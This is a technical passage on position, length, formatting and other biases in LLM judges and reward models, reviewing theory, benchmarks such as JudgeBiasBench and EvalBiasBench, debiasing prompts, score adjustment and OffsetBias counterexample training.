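Balanced order removes the reward for using position, but it doesn't make the network insensitive to order. Nearly all language models are transformers, which build a representation of each token over many layers, using attention to mix in information from other tokens. Most use causal attention, in which a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The representation of the second answer can therefore draw on the first answer, but the representation of the first can't draw on the second.

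Causal attention also favours early tokens, and the effect grows with each layer. Suppose each of three tokens draws equally on itself and every token before it. After one layer, a third of the last token's content comes from each of the three. After two layers, 61% comes from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from itself, because the later tokens already contained some of the first. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that in networks made only of attention layers, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added.

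Positional encoding, which gives the network each token's position, often counteracts the bias towards earlier text by weakening attention over distance. Wu and colleagues calculate the combined effect for a simple encoding with decay strength m. After t layers, a token draws most heavily on text about t/(e^m − 1) tokens back. With m = 0.1, that is about 285 tokens back for 30 layers and 570 for 60, so adding layers shifts the emphasis towards earlier text.

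Real transformers also have residual connections, which carry each token's own representation forward from layer to layer. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) adds these to the analysis and finds that a collapse onto the first token is no longer inevitable. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, its predictions fitted the measured influence of tokens much better than attention-only theory did. According to *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026), causal attention and residual connections together favour the beginning and end of a prompt over the middle even before training, and standard pretraining leaves this pattern in place. The paper doesn't rule out that other training could overcome it.

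An experiment by Wu and colleagues is the best evidence that balanced data aren't enough to prevent position bias. They trained small networks to find the item in a list of eight that matched a query, and made the matching item equally likely to be in any position. The trained networks still showed position bias, and adding layers shifted it towards early items. These were attention networks with a small classifier on top, and they weren't judging anything, so the result shows only that position bias can remain after balanced training.

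A judge that attends more closely to the first answer may not favour it, since it might also detect more of that answer's faults. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, tested judges on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known winners. Qwen-1.5 with 4 billion parameters was right 77% of the time when the better answer came second, but only 30% when it came first. The version with 110 billion parameters was right 76% of the time when the better answer came second and 87% when it came first. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to favour the first answer and smaller ones the last. This roughly fits the theory of depth, although models of different sizes differ in much besides depth.

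Wang and colleagues' remedy for position bias changes the architecture and needs no training. Causal attention and positional encoding are the only parts of a transformer whose output depends on the order of the answers, so they alter both. The two answers attend to each other in both directions, and each gets a position based on how strongly the text being processed attends to it. They prove that the output then can't depend on the original order. On RewardBench's reasoning pairs, the accuracy of Llama-3-70B rose from 78.9% to 87.6%, though judging took about twice as long. The method doesn't correct length bias, and a pilot version that summed attention over each answer instead of averaging it replaced position bias with length bias.

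Training on balanced data penalises a position effect, but only slightly when the effect is small. Suppose a judge has the weight of 1.10 for quality from the worked example, plus a weight of 0.20 for whichever answer comes first. Its average loss on balanced data is 0.566, compared with 0.562 without the position weight. Yet if it always reports the likelier winner, it will pick the first answer every time it rates the two as equally good. This fits a finding cited in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) that position bias is most pronounced when the answers are close in quality.

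### Which cues a judge actually uses

The formal accounts describe what training rewards, but a judge also has tendencies from pretraining, and it may represent some features more easily than others. The weight it gives each cue therefore has to be measured, and even identifying the cue can be difficult. Xu and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini always preferred an answer with authoritative-sounding elaboration to a terse one with equal content, but penalised answers padded with obvious filler. A theory with a single weight for length would get one of these results wrong.

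The strength of a bias also varies widely between judges. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping the answers produced inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of pairs for Llama3-8B, 44.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model and 25.3% for Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.

Even for a single judge, a position weight measured on one task may not carry over to another. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates a weight of −2.35 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on SummEval, where a negative weight means favouring the second answer. This is larger in magnitude than any weight in the worked example. On Xu and colleagues' factual questions, the estimate for the same model was +0.05, or almost no position bias. The two studies also differ in their prompts and statistical models, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

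## Tests that alter the answers and leave the judge untrained

Researchers can measure how much a cue matters to a judge by changing the cue and seeing whether the verdict changes. They start with pairs of answers where they know which is better, usually from human labels, and record the judge's verdicts. Then they change one cue in each pair, for example by adding an invented citation to the worse answer. After checking that the better answer is still better, they give the altered pairs to the same judge and count how many verdicts change. They don't need the judge's weights or training data, so the test works on commercial models as well as open ones.

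### Swapping the order

The simplest alteration is to swap the order of the two answers, which leaves their quality unchanged. This test measures the judge's positional agreement, the share of pairs on which it gives the same verdict in both orders.

Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of answers in both orders and picks the same answer both times in 70 of them. Its positional agreement is 70%. If, in the other 30 pairs, it picked whichever answer came first in 27 and whichever came second in 3, it favours the first position. An even split would look more like random inconsistency.

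*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured positional agreement on 500 pairs from Chatbot Arena. Agreement was 87.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 83.7% for Google's Gemma 4, and 80.0% for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Even Claude Opus 4.6 changed its choice on about one pair in eight. Some of those changes may be random inconsistency rather than an effect of order.

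CALM, the benchmark of twelve bias types, includes a control for verdicts that change even when the answers are unaltered. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked each judge for a verdict on a pair of answers, then for a second verdict on the same pair and another on an altered version. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the alteration, and the consistency rate is the share that stay the same when the judge repeats the unaltered comparison.

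Comparing swaps with repeats makes a large difference to the estimated effect of order. On 439 pairs from preference datasets, ChatGPT changed 43.4% of its verdicts after a swap and 9.4% on a repeat, so order seems to account for about 34 points. GPT-4-Turbo changed 18.2% after a swap and 14.4% on a repeat, which leaves less than 4 points for order. Claude 3.5 changed 16.8% after a swap and 8.5% on a repeat, which leaves about 8 points. Claude 3.5 looks less affected by order than GPT-4-Turbo by robustness rate alone, but the comparison with repeats suggests the opposite.

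### Rewriting the answers

Most other cues are part of the text, so the researcher has to rewrite an answer to change them. CALM uses GPT-4o for this. In one example, both answers correctly give 11 as the dot product of two vectors. For the length test, GPT-4o padded one answer with chatty filler. For the test of authority bias, a preference for answers that cite sources, GPT-4o added a reference to an invented book on basic arithmetic.

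Lengthening an answer changed from 2.3% (GPT-4o) to 11.6% (Qwen2-72B) of verdicts, while repeating the judgements on the same set of factual questions changed at most 3%. Giving an answer an emotional tone changed far more verdicts, between 19.6% and 34.9%, and the judges generally preferred answers without the emotion.

Ye and colleagues report that bias was stronger on the preference datasets than on the factual questions. They suggest that the preference answers are closer in quality, which makes a verdict easier to overturn. This is plausible, but they tested different biases on the two kinds of data, and repeat verdicts were also less stable on the preference data. The large effect of emotional tone appeared on the factual questions, where, on that explanation, wider quality gaps should have made verdicts harder to overturn.

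The robustness rate also measures only whether a verdict changes, not whether it is correct. It falls by the same amount whether a judge abandons a correct verdict or corrects a mistake. If a judge wrongly prefers an answer both before and after GPT-4o lengthens it, the verdict counts as robust.

### JudgeBiasBench and the bias sensitivity rate

Zhou and colleagues built the benchmark JudgeBiasBench around their definition of bias, and it uses human labels to tell these changes apart. They sampled 500 pairs for each of twelve biases from HelpSteer3-Preference, a large collection of human comparisons. For every bias except length, they excluded pairs in which the rejected answer was more than twice as long as the chosen one, so that length wouldn't distort the result.

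How they injected the cue depends on the bias:

- For length, formatting and five other features of the text, Gemini-2.0-Flash rewrote both answers. It weakened or removed the feature in the better answer and added it to the worse one.
- For gender and race, they put a statement such as "I am a woman" in front of the better answer.
- For the bandwagon effect, a pull towards majority opinion, they told the judge that most people preferred the worse answer.
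- For superficial reflection, they showed the better answer first and inserted a phrase about stopping to think between the two, as if the second answer were a considered revision.
- For position, they moved the better answer from first place to second.

A stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, then re-judged the pairs with rewritten text or added identities. Zhou and colleagues kept only those on which it agreed with the original human label, which left 4,504 cases.

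Their measure is the bias sensitivity rate (BSR), the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong once the cue is injected:

BSR = (verdicts right before and wrong after) / (verdicts right before)

Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 original pairs. After the injection, 20 of those 80 verdicts are wrong, while 5 of the 20 original mistakes are now right. The BSR is 20/80, or 25%. Accuracy falls by only 15 points, from 80% to 65%, because the 5 newly correct verdicts count towards accuracy but not towards BSR. BSR leaves out the original mistakes, which is meant to separate bias from error.

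The table gives results for eight of the 18 judges that Zhou and colleagues tested. All figures are percentages, and accuracy is measured on the original pairs. The last two rows show reward models, which score one answer at a time and so were given only nine of the twelve tests.

| Judge | Accuracy | Overall BSR | Length BSR | Formatting BSR | Position BSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9 | 10.2 | 11.2 | 22.1 | 9.6 |
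| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8 | 26.9 | 36.2 | 42.2 | 30.0 |
| Selene-1-Mini (8B) | 75.2 | 23.9 | 23.9 | 47.9 | 15.1 |
| JudgeLM-7B | 53.4 | 31.6 | 59.1 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Auto-J-13B | 65.6 | 38.5 | 73.8 | 61.9 | 15.5 |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 66.1 | 42.4 | 51.2 | 53.2 | 30.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0 | 11.4 | 15.5 | 20.4 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.1 | 23.3 | 38.2 | 35.2 | – |

The two reward models are almost equally accurate on the original pairs, yet one has twice the BSR of the other. A developer who compared them on an ordinary benchmark would see no reason to prefer either.

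JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus, which were tuned specifically for judging, did worse than Qwen2.5-7B, which was not. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that current tuning may encourage judges to rely on superficial features. However, the comparison isn't controlled, because the tuned judges come from different base models and were less accurate even without an injected cue. Tuning evidently doesn't have to make a judge more sensitive to cues, since Selene, another tuned judge, had a BSR of 23.9%, compared with 31.6% for the untuned Llama-3.1-8B.

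Low accuracy also makes BSR harder to interpret. A judge that chose at random would be right on half the original pairs and would get half of those wrong the second time. Its BSR would be 50%, higher than the overall figure for any judge in the benchmark, even though it would have no bias towards long answers. JudgeLM was right only 53.4% of the time, so part of its 31.6% BSR may be instability. BSR has no equivalent of CALM's repeat judgment with which to estimate that instability and subtract it.

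### Verdicts that change in the other direction

Zhou and colleagues also report how many verdicts went from wrong to right, which helps with this problem. A judge that is merely unstable should gain roughly as many correct verdicts as it loses, at least if it starts near 50% accuracy. For Auto-J, 1,149 verdicts became wrong and 201 became right, lowering its accuracy by 21 percentage points. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 384 became wrong and 291 became right, lowering its accuracy by about 2 points. The two judges' accuracy losses therefore differ by a factor of ten, compared with a factor of four for their BSRs.

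For the Skywork reward model in the table, 288 verdicts became wrong and 243 became right, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.056). A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so the changes must come from the rewriting, but many of them went against the injected cue. An 11.4% BSR therefore doesn't mean that the cue itself changed the verdict on 11.4% of pairs. Any rewrite, even a neutral paraphrase, would probably change some close verdicts, and we can't know how many without testing neutral paraphrases.

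More seriously, BSR can't detect a judge that penalises the cue. Suppose the judge that was right on 80 of 100 pairs penalises long answers. When the worse answer in each pair is lengthened, the judge keeps all 80 correct verdicts and corrects 10 of its 20 mistakes. Its BSR is 0% and its accuracy rises to 90%, so it looks both unbiased and more capable. But length has changed its verdicts, and it would do badly on pairs where the better answer needs to be long. A researcher would have to add the cue to the better answer as well to detect this bias.

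The position test has the same weakness, because the better answer always starts in first place. A judge might pick whichever answer comes second in 40 of 100 pairs and the better answer in the other 60. With the better answer first, it is right on those 60 pairs. It is still right on all of them after the swap, so its BSR is 0%, even though its positional agreement is only 60%.

This arrangement can also inflate accuracy on the original pairs. Qwen3-8B was right on 86.4% of the pairs in the position test when the better answer came first, compared with 75.8% across the whole benchmark. After the swap, it was no longer right on 45.8% of the pairs it had judged correctly, so some of its apparent accuracy came from favouring the first answer.

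### Whether quality stays the same

Rewriting can change quality by accident. Two doctoral students checked 100 rewritten pairs from the finished benchmark and found that the originally better answer was still better in 97. They also found the intended cue in 15 of the 16 length pairs. Quality held up least well in the formatting pairs, where the originally better answer was still better in 14 of 16. Sixteen pairs are too few for a firm estimate, but formatting is also the cue with the highest BSR for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of the formatting verdicts counted as biased may have been reasonable, because the rewriting had improved the answer.

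The automatic check may itself distort the test. It removed 209 of the 500 length pairs. In some of them, the rewriting had presumably improved the worse answer, but in others the extra length may have biased Gemini-2.5-Pro's verdict. Pairs of the second kind would be some of the most revealing in a test of length bias, and removing them makes the test easier, especially for judges that resemble Gemini. The students checked only pairs that had passed, so their result doesn't measure how many good test cases were lost.

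The injected cues can also be cruder than natural ones. Few real answers to a coding question begin by stating the writer's race, and a judge might reasonably mark down such an opening as irrelevant. Prompts rarely report how most people voted, either. Because Gemini-2.0-Flash moved the two answers in opposite directions, the contrast between them may be wider than in an ordinary pair. A BSR measures how easily a particular manipulation overturns a verdict. Estimating how often the bias affects real judgments would also require knowing how common such contrasts are in practice.

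### Tests on equally good answers

A judge's preference is easier to see when the two answers are equally good. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) built such pairs for five judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B. In one set, each pair gives the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, so an unbiased judge should call it a tie.

The bias score is the share of verdicts for one version minus the share for the other. If a judge picks Markdown in 44 of 50 pairs and prose in 6, its score is (44 − 6)/50 = 0.76. A negative score would mean the judge favours prose, so this measure can detect a penalty against Markdown that BSR would miss.

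In the latest version of the study, position bias is at most 0.04, and style bias ranges from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first version, style bias ranged from 0.76 to 0.92, but Soumik had always put the Markdown answer first, so any preference for the first answer counted as a preference for Markdown. He later added a mirrored copy of each pair, with the prose answer first, and averaged the two scores. A judge that scores 0.9 with Markdown first and 0.5 with Markdown second would now get 0.7.

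Mirroring may not explain the whole drop. GPT-4o's accuracy on LLMBar, the benchmark of deliberately misleading pairs, also falls from 81.4% to 73.4% between the versions with the same basic prompt. That test doesn't use mirrored pairs, so the verdicts themselves seem to have changed.

Soumik measured position bias on pairs of identical answers, so the finding of almost none also needs qualification. A judge can easily notice that two identical texts match and declare a tie. On ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human votes, Soumik ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie when the verdicts disagreed. This raised Llama's ties from 14 in 400 to 67. Some of the increase could be random variation, but order probably affects these judges' verdicts more than the 0.04 figure implies.

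The first version reported that all five judges preferred shorter answers. Soumik had padded 50 answers and scored each pair as if the longer text came first, which was wrong for 16 of them. In the later version, which uses actual lengths, Llama (+0.44), Gemini Pro (+0.40) and Gemini Flash (+0.24) favour the longer answer, and GPT-4o is nearly neutral (−0.04). Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favours the shorter answer (−0.12), but that is a net difference of only six verdicts across 50 pairs.

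A preference for Markdown may not be a bias. Headings and lists may make a technical answer easier to read, and style bias was strongest on technical and factual topics. On mathematics, Gemini Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the Markdown version every time, while on creative writing their scores were 0.25 and 0. To check whether people share the preference, Soumik and one volunteer judged 30 of the pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time, compared with 97% for Gemini Pro and 53% for GPT-4o. This is weak evidence, because the two people agreed on only 53% of pairs and one of them ran the study, but the gap between their choices and Gemini Pro's is large.

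These scores can't be converted into a rate of wrong verdicts, because a judge whose preference decides every comparison between equally good answers might never choose a worse answer over a better one. A study of a retrained judge needs both the score on equal pairs, which shows whether the judge favours or penalises a cue, and BSR, which tests whether the cue can outweigh quality.

### Comparing two answers or scoring one

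The effect of a cue also depends on whether the judge reads both answers and picks one (a pairwise protocol) or scores each without seeing the other, with the higher score winning (a single-answer protocol). Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, added distracting features to lower-quality answers under both protocols. Pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for single-answer scores.

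Part of this difference may be mechanical. If one answer scores 6 out of 10 and the other scores 8, a cue worth one point doesn't change the ranking.

Scoring answers separately doesn't always make a judge more accurate. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wang, Zhang and Choi in which GPT-4o was right on 90.5% of RewardBench pairs when it compared the answers and on 88.0% when it scored them separately. Smaller models were more accurate when scoring separately. A developer who switches a strong judge to separate scoring could therefore lose some accuracy but gain resistance to cues, while a small judge might improve on both.

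### Prompting and voting

Retraining a judge takes data and computing power, so it is worth doing only if it works better than methods that leave the judge untrained. Soumik compared nine ways of using the same five judges: a plain prompt, swapping the order of the answers, voting among repeated verdicts from one model, voting among models from different families, a scoring rubric, step-by-step reasoning, a reference answer, and two combinations. The study gives figures for five of the nine methods. The cheaper combination uses a rubric and step-by-step reasoning with the answers in both orders, which doubles the cost.

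The table shows the percentage of verdicts that match the human labels. MT-Bench comes before the slash and LLMBar after it.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Swap | Step by step | Cheaper combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 83.5 | 66.7 / 76.0 | 66.2 / 83.5 | 65.5 / 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 74.0 | 58.8 / 70.0 | 65.2 / 87.0 | 69.5 / 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 73.4 | 66.5 / 62.3 | 65.4 / 76.4 | 65.7 / 65.3 |
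| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 / 66.5 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 66.0 / 70.5 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 80.0 | 68.2 / 78.5 | 65.5 / 83.0 | 71.0 / 81.0 |

Swapping the order of the answers lowered agreement for every judge on LLMBar. The method records a tie whenever the judge's verdicts in the two orders disagree, but one answer in each LLMBar pair is always better, so a tie is always wrong. On MT-Bench, people recorded ties in 24% of the pairs, so a tie can be correct there. Step-by-step reasoning is the safest choice in these results because it never reduced agreement on either benchmark, although most of its gains were small.

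Better agreement with people didn't always mean less bias. The combination raised Claude's agreement on MT-Bench by 11.5 points, but it also raised its style bias from 0.68 to 0.73 and moved its length score from −0.12 to +0.14. Step-by-step reasoning reduced style bias for Claude (from 0.68 to 0.49) and Gemini Pro (from 0.76 to 0.60), but the same prompt moved GPT-4o's length score from −0.04 to +0.26. No strategy reduced length bias consistently, so developers concerned mainly with length still have good reason to consider retraining.

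### Warning the judge

A judge may be able to recognise a bias when asked, yet fail to correct for it when judging. When Ye and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 to identify injected cues, it recognised every case of padding and 84% of the fake citations. Yin and colleagues tried two ways of getting judges to apply this ability to their verdicts. The first is a warning in the prompt that names and describes the bias. The second, self-debiasing, has the judge give a verdict, examine it for signs of the bias, and then decide again.

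The tests covered seven biases, mostly using altered pairs in which the wrong answer contains the biasing cue. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of them, plus positional agreement. Each cell lists the results for the standard prompt, the warning and self-debiasing, in that order.

| Judge | Fake citations | Length | Formatting | Positional agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 / 90.6 / 84.4 | 94.0 / 95.2 / 98.6 | 97.6 / 96.8 / 98.4 | 87.4 / 85.6 / 91.8 |
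| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 / 82.8 / 82.4 | 95.0 / 94.4 / 95.8 | 95.2 / 94.6 / 97.2 | 80.0 / 83.9 / 78.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 51.0 / 74.8 / 65.6 | 76.4 / 75.4 / 91.6 | 91.2 / 90.8 / 95.6 | 83.7 / 86.4 / 87.8 |

Self-debiasing improved 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, all except positional agreement for gpt-oss-120b. It also did better overall than a separately trained bias detector. The warning worked best against fake citations but slightly reduced all three judges' accuracy on formatting.

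Yin and colleagues examined why self-debiasing worked less well on citations. With the standard prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 misjudged 106 of the 500 pairs. Self-debiasing corrected 28 of these errors, while the warning corrected 62. When Claude reviewed its verdict, it typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still classed the verdict as unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

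The accuracy figures can't rule out over-correction, because the answer with citations is always wrong in the citation test. Yin and colleagues report that self-debiasing did not turn correct verdicts on these pairs into wrong ones, but a judge that penalises citations would also keep those verdicts, because the correct answer has no citations. Detecting over-correction would require pairs in which the correct answer has genuine citations.

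The method also depends on knowing which biases to look for. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.0% on length with the standard prompt, 94.8% with a general instruction to check for systematic bias, and 98.6% with an instruction that named length. The general instruction worked as well as the specific one on positional agreement. Yin and colleagues describe the general version as nearly as effective, but this seems to overstate its effect on length and on citations, where it achieved about a third of the specific instruction's gain. Listing all seven biases worked better than the general instruction on both, reaching 97.8% on length and matching the specific instruction on citations.

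### Adjusting the scores

UDA, short for Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment, corrects the ratings that come out of a judge's comparisons. These are Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the winner of each comparison gains points and the loser gives them up. If model A has rating R, its new rating after a comparison is

R + K(r − p)

Here r is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, p is A's chance of winning based on the current ratings, and K controls the size of the change. With equal ratings, p is 0.5, so at the usual K of 32 the winner gains 16 points. UDA uses a small neural network to choose K and replace r with a value between 0 and 1. If it chose K = 20 and r = 0.7, A would gain only 4 points.

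The network takes as input numerical representations of both answers and of the judge's own answer to the same prompt, so it can learn to discount a win when the winning answer resembles what the judge would have written. Training uses no human labels. Instead, it moves each judge's ratings towards the average of all the judges' unadjusted ratings, on the theory that their individual preferences partly cancel out.

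Zhang and colleagues trained UDA on verdicts from ten models that also served as the judges, then applied it to 100 new prompts with human labels. The spread between judges' ratings fell by 63.4%, and the average correlation between a judge's ratings and the human ones rose from 0.651 to 0.812. But simply averaging the judges' original ratings gave a correlation of 0.89 with the human ones. Someone who already has verdicts from all ten judges would apparently do better to average them. UDA looks more useful for correcting a single judge once its network has been trained.

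Agreement between judges is a poor guide to accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues removed the information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed even more closely, but their correlation with human judgments fell to 0.510, below its starting value.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that UDA could also reinforce a bias that most judges share. If most judges favour long answers, their average will too, and training would pull an unbiased judge towards that preference. Length bias is a likely example, since three of Soumik's five judges favoured padded answers.

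## Training on counterexamples

When prompting and averaging don't reduce bias enough, developers can change what the judge learns. In July 2024, Park and colleagues at the South Korean company NCSOFT released OffsetBias, a set of 8,504 counterexamples. They added it to ordinary training data to offset the biases in that data.

### Six bias types and EvalBiasBench

To choose their targets, Park and colleagues ran six judges, including GPT-4 and Llama-3-8B, on existing benchmarks and studied the wrong verdicts. When they suspected a bias, they gathered or wrote more examples of the same kind, and accepted it only if most of the judges did badly on those too. Six types passed:

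- Length bias: the judge prefers the longer answer, however poor it is.
- Concreteness bias: the judge trusts specific details. Asked whether exercise is good for mental health, one wrong answer cites a 2019 study and a figure of 200 minutes a week, then claims that exercise can cure the problem.
- Empty reference bias: the user asks for a summary but forgets to include the text. The judge prefers an answer that invents the content to one that asks for it.
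- Content continuation bias: the judge prefers an answer that continues the text supplied with the instruction, instead of doing what the instruction asks.
- Nested instruction bias: the supplied text contains a question of its own, and the judge prefers an answer to that question.
- Familiar knowledge bias: the judge prefers a common fact or idiom to an answer that fits the instruction.

Only length and concreteness are clearly cues. In the other four types, the worse answer responds to the wrong thing, so a judge that prefers it may have misread the instruction, which would be an error rather than a bias.

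Park and colleagues also considered and rejected three other biases: preferences for bullet points, for wording that overlaps with the instruction, and for a friendly tone. They may have rejected the bullet-point bias too soon, since formatting overturned Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts more often than any other cue in JudgeBiasBench.

EvalBiasBench, their test for the six types, has 80 cases, with 12 to 17 for each type, which they took from existing test sets or wrote by hand. In every case, the wrong answer has the feature that judges favour. Outside the length cases, neither answer is more than twice as long as the other, because one of their own judges began to lose accuracy beyond that ratio. They run each case with the answers in both orders, which gives 160 verdicts. A judge that chose at random would get half of them right.

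In one example of length bias, the prompt asks for a quick adventure story containing the words "sailors" and "boat". The short story uses both words and the long one uses neither, but GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama-3-8B and Prometheus 2 all picked the long one. Prometheus 2 wrote that both stories included the required words.

### Making the pairs

Park and colleagues first asked GPT-4 to write wrong answers that displayed a particular bias, but they found it hard to get answers that were difficult enough. Asking it to include errors worked better, and its usual style supplied many of the bias cues without further prompting.

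They used two methods. The off-topic method takes a good answer to a slightly different question and presents it as an answer to the original one. One of their published examples starts from the instruction "Come up with a list of 10 things people can do to conserve energy":

1. GPT-4 writes a similar instruction whose correct answer would look right for the original but wouldn't be. Here it asks for 10 ways that households can reduce their water usage.
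2. GPT-4 checks that the two instructions really ask for different things.
3. The chosen answer comes from GPT-3.5, a weaker model, or from the dataset that supplied the instruction. In this case it is ten short lines, such as "Turn off lights when not in use".
4. GPT-4 answers the instruction about water. It opens with "Certainly!" and gives ten headed items with a sentence or two of explanation each. This becomes the rejected answer to the instruction about energy.
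5. Two judges compare the answers. One is GPT-3.5, and the other is a Llama-3-8B judge trained only on ordinary data. If both pick the chosen answer, Park and colleagues discard the pair as too easy.

This pair survived, so at least one of the judges preferred advice on saving water to advice on saving energy.

In the erroneous method, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus writes an answer with a deliberate flaw. The answer may contain a wrong fact, cover only part of the request, go off topic, omit something necessary, or depart slightly from the instruction. For a question about how to create an online store, the rejected answer says that the owner first needs a physical shop, then gives sensible advice about platforms, payments and security. GPT-4 checks that the answer is wrong, and the pair then goes to the same two judges.

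The filters removed about 60% of what the models produced. That left 3,062 off-topic pairs and 5,442 erroneous ones.

Discarding easy pairs makes sense, but the filter may also concentrate mislabelled pairs. If GPT-4 wrongly judges a sound answer to be faulty, competent judges will disagree with the label, and the filter will keep the pair as a difficult one. The only safeguard Park and colleagues describe against this is GPT-4's own check.

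### Results for the generative judge

Park and colleagues tuned Llama-3-8B once on about 268,600 ordinary examples and once on the same examples plus OffsetBias. Only 71,800 of the ordinary examples are pairs of answers, and the rest train the judge to score a single answer. OffsetBias therefore makes up 3% of the second training set but 11% of its pairs.

The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on EvalBiasBench.

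| Bias type | Verdicts | Untuned | Ordinary data | With OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 34 | 23.5 | 76.5 | 85.3 |
| Concreteness | 28 | 53.6 | 92.9 | 100.0 |
| Empty reference | 26 | 61.5 | 34.6 | 92.3 |
| Content continuation | 24 | 79.2 | 83.3 | 95.8 |
| Nested instruction | 24 | 41.7 | 29.2 | 50.0 |
| Familiar knowledge | 24 | 58.3 | 75.0 | 83.3 |
| All | 160 | 51.2 | 66.3 | 85.0 |

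OffsetBias raised the judge's total accuracy from 66.3% to 85.0%, close to GPT-4o's 86.9%. Of the 30 additional correct verdicts, 15 were on empty references, where ordinary data had made the judge worse, and only 5 were on length and concreteness, the two clear cues.

Most of the improvement on length came from the ordinary data, which raised accuracy from 23.5% to 76.5%. An audit of that data wouldn't have predicted this, because in UltraFeedback, its largest component, the chosen answers are longer on average than the rejected ones. The counterexamples seem to have mainly taught the judge to detect when an answer doesn't respond to the instruction. Even so, the judge only reached chance level on nested instructions, where GPT-4o scored 91.7%.

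The judge also got better at evaluating ordinary chatbot answers. Its agreement with human votes on MT-Bench rose from 73.7% to 77.9%. Its average positional agreement across three benchmarks rose from 79.5% to 89.0%, above GPT-4o's 85.9%. The developers reported these figures themselves, and Zhou and colleagues later retested the dataset.

### How much of the gain comes from resemblance to the test

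The largest gains outside EvalBiasBench were on LLMBar. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced this benchmark, which has 419 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. In one pair, the question is what happened in Catalonia on 1 October 2017. The right answer is a single sentence saying there was an independence referendum, while the wrong one is a paragraph about Catalan culture and politics that never mentions the vote.

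For most of the misleading pairs, Zeng and colleagues generated candidates and dropped those that judges based on ChatGPT mostly got right. They then checked and edited the rest by hand. On a sample of 80 pairs from the whole benchmark, two experts agreed 94% of the time. GPT-4 was right on 73.1% of the misleading pairs with a plain prompt, and on 80.8% when the prompt also listed general rules for judging. Adding step-by-step reasoning to those rules lowered its accuracy to 76.6%, which did not happen in Soumik's tests of newer judges.

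The table shows how Zeng and colleagues obtained the worse answers, with the accuracy of Park and colleagues' two judges in per cent.

| Subset | Pairs | Worse answer | Ordinary data | With OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | From existing preference data | 81.5 | 86.5 |
| Neighbor | 134 | Answers a similar instruction from the same dataset | 64.2 | 81.0 |
| GPTInst | 92 | Answers a similar instruction that GPT-4 wrote | 73.4 | 91.8 |
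| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4's deliberately unhelpful answer | 59.6 | 60.6 |
| Manual | 46 | Constructed by hand | 57.6 | 71.7 |

The average over LLMBar's four misleading subsets rose from 63.7% to 76.3%. But Park and colleagues adapted their off-topic method from one of those subsets, GPTInst, and their prompt for writing the similar instruction is nearly identical. The pairs in the Neighbor subset are built the same way, except that the similar instruction comes from a search instead of GPT-4. GPTInst and Neighbor together make up 54% of LLMBar and show the largest gains.

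The prompts for the erroneous method also come partly from LLMBar, opening with much of the wording that Zeng and colleagues used for its GPTOut subset. The judge gained only one correct verdict on GPTOut, however, so similar prompts don't guarantee a better score.

Park and colleagues then retrained the judge without each component of their method. The table gives its accuracy on all of LLMBar, on MT-Bench, and on HHH-Alignment, a benchmark of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The first row averages the published subset scores, weighted by subset size, to make it comparable with the others.

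| Training data | LLMBar | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 69.1 | 84.6 | 76.2 |
| With OffsetBias | 81.4 | 88.7 | 80.5 |
| Without off-topic pairs | 67.2 | 88.5 | 80.1 |
| Without erroneous pairs | 77.6 | 83.3 | 77.1 |
| Without swapping the order | 76.4 | 88.5 | 78.7 |

Without the off-topic pairs, accuracy on LLMBar falls from 81.4% to 67.2%, which is no better than with ordinary data alone. The gain therefore depends on the off-topic pairs, which are built in the same way as many of the test items.

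On the other two benchmarks, removing the off-topic pairs has little effect, while removing the erroneous pairs eliminates most or all of the gain. A developer whose judge will mostly compare ordinary chatbot answers therefore has more reason to use the erroneous pairs than the off-topic ones.

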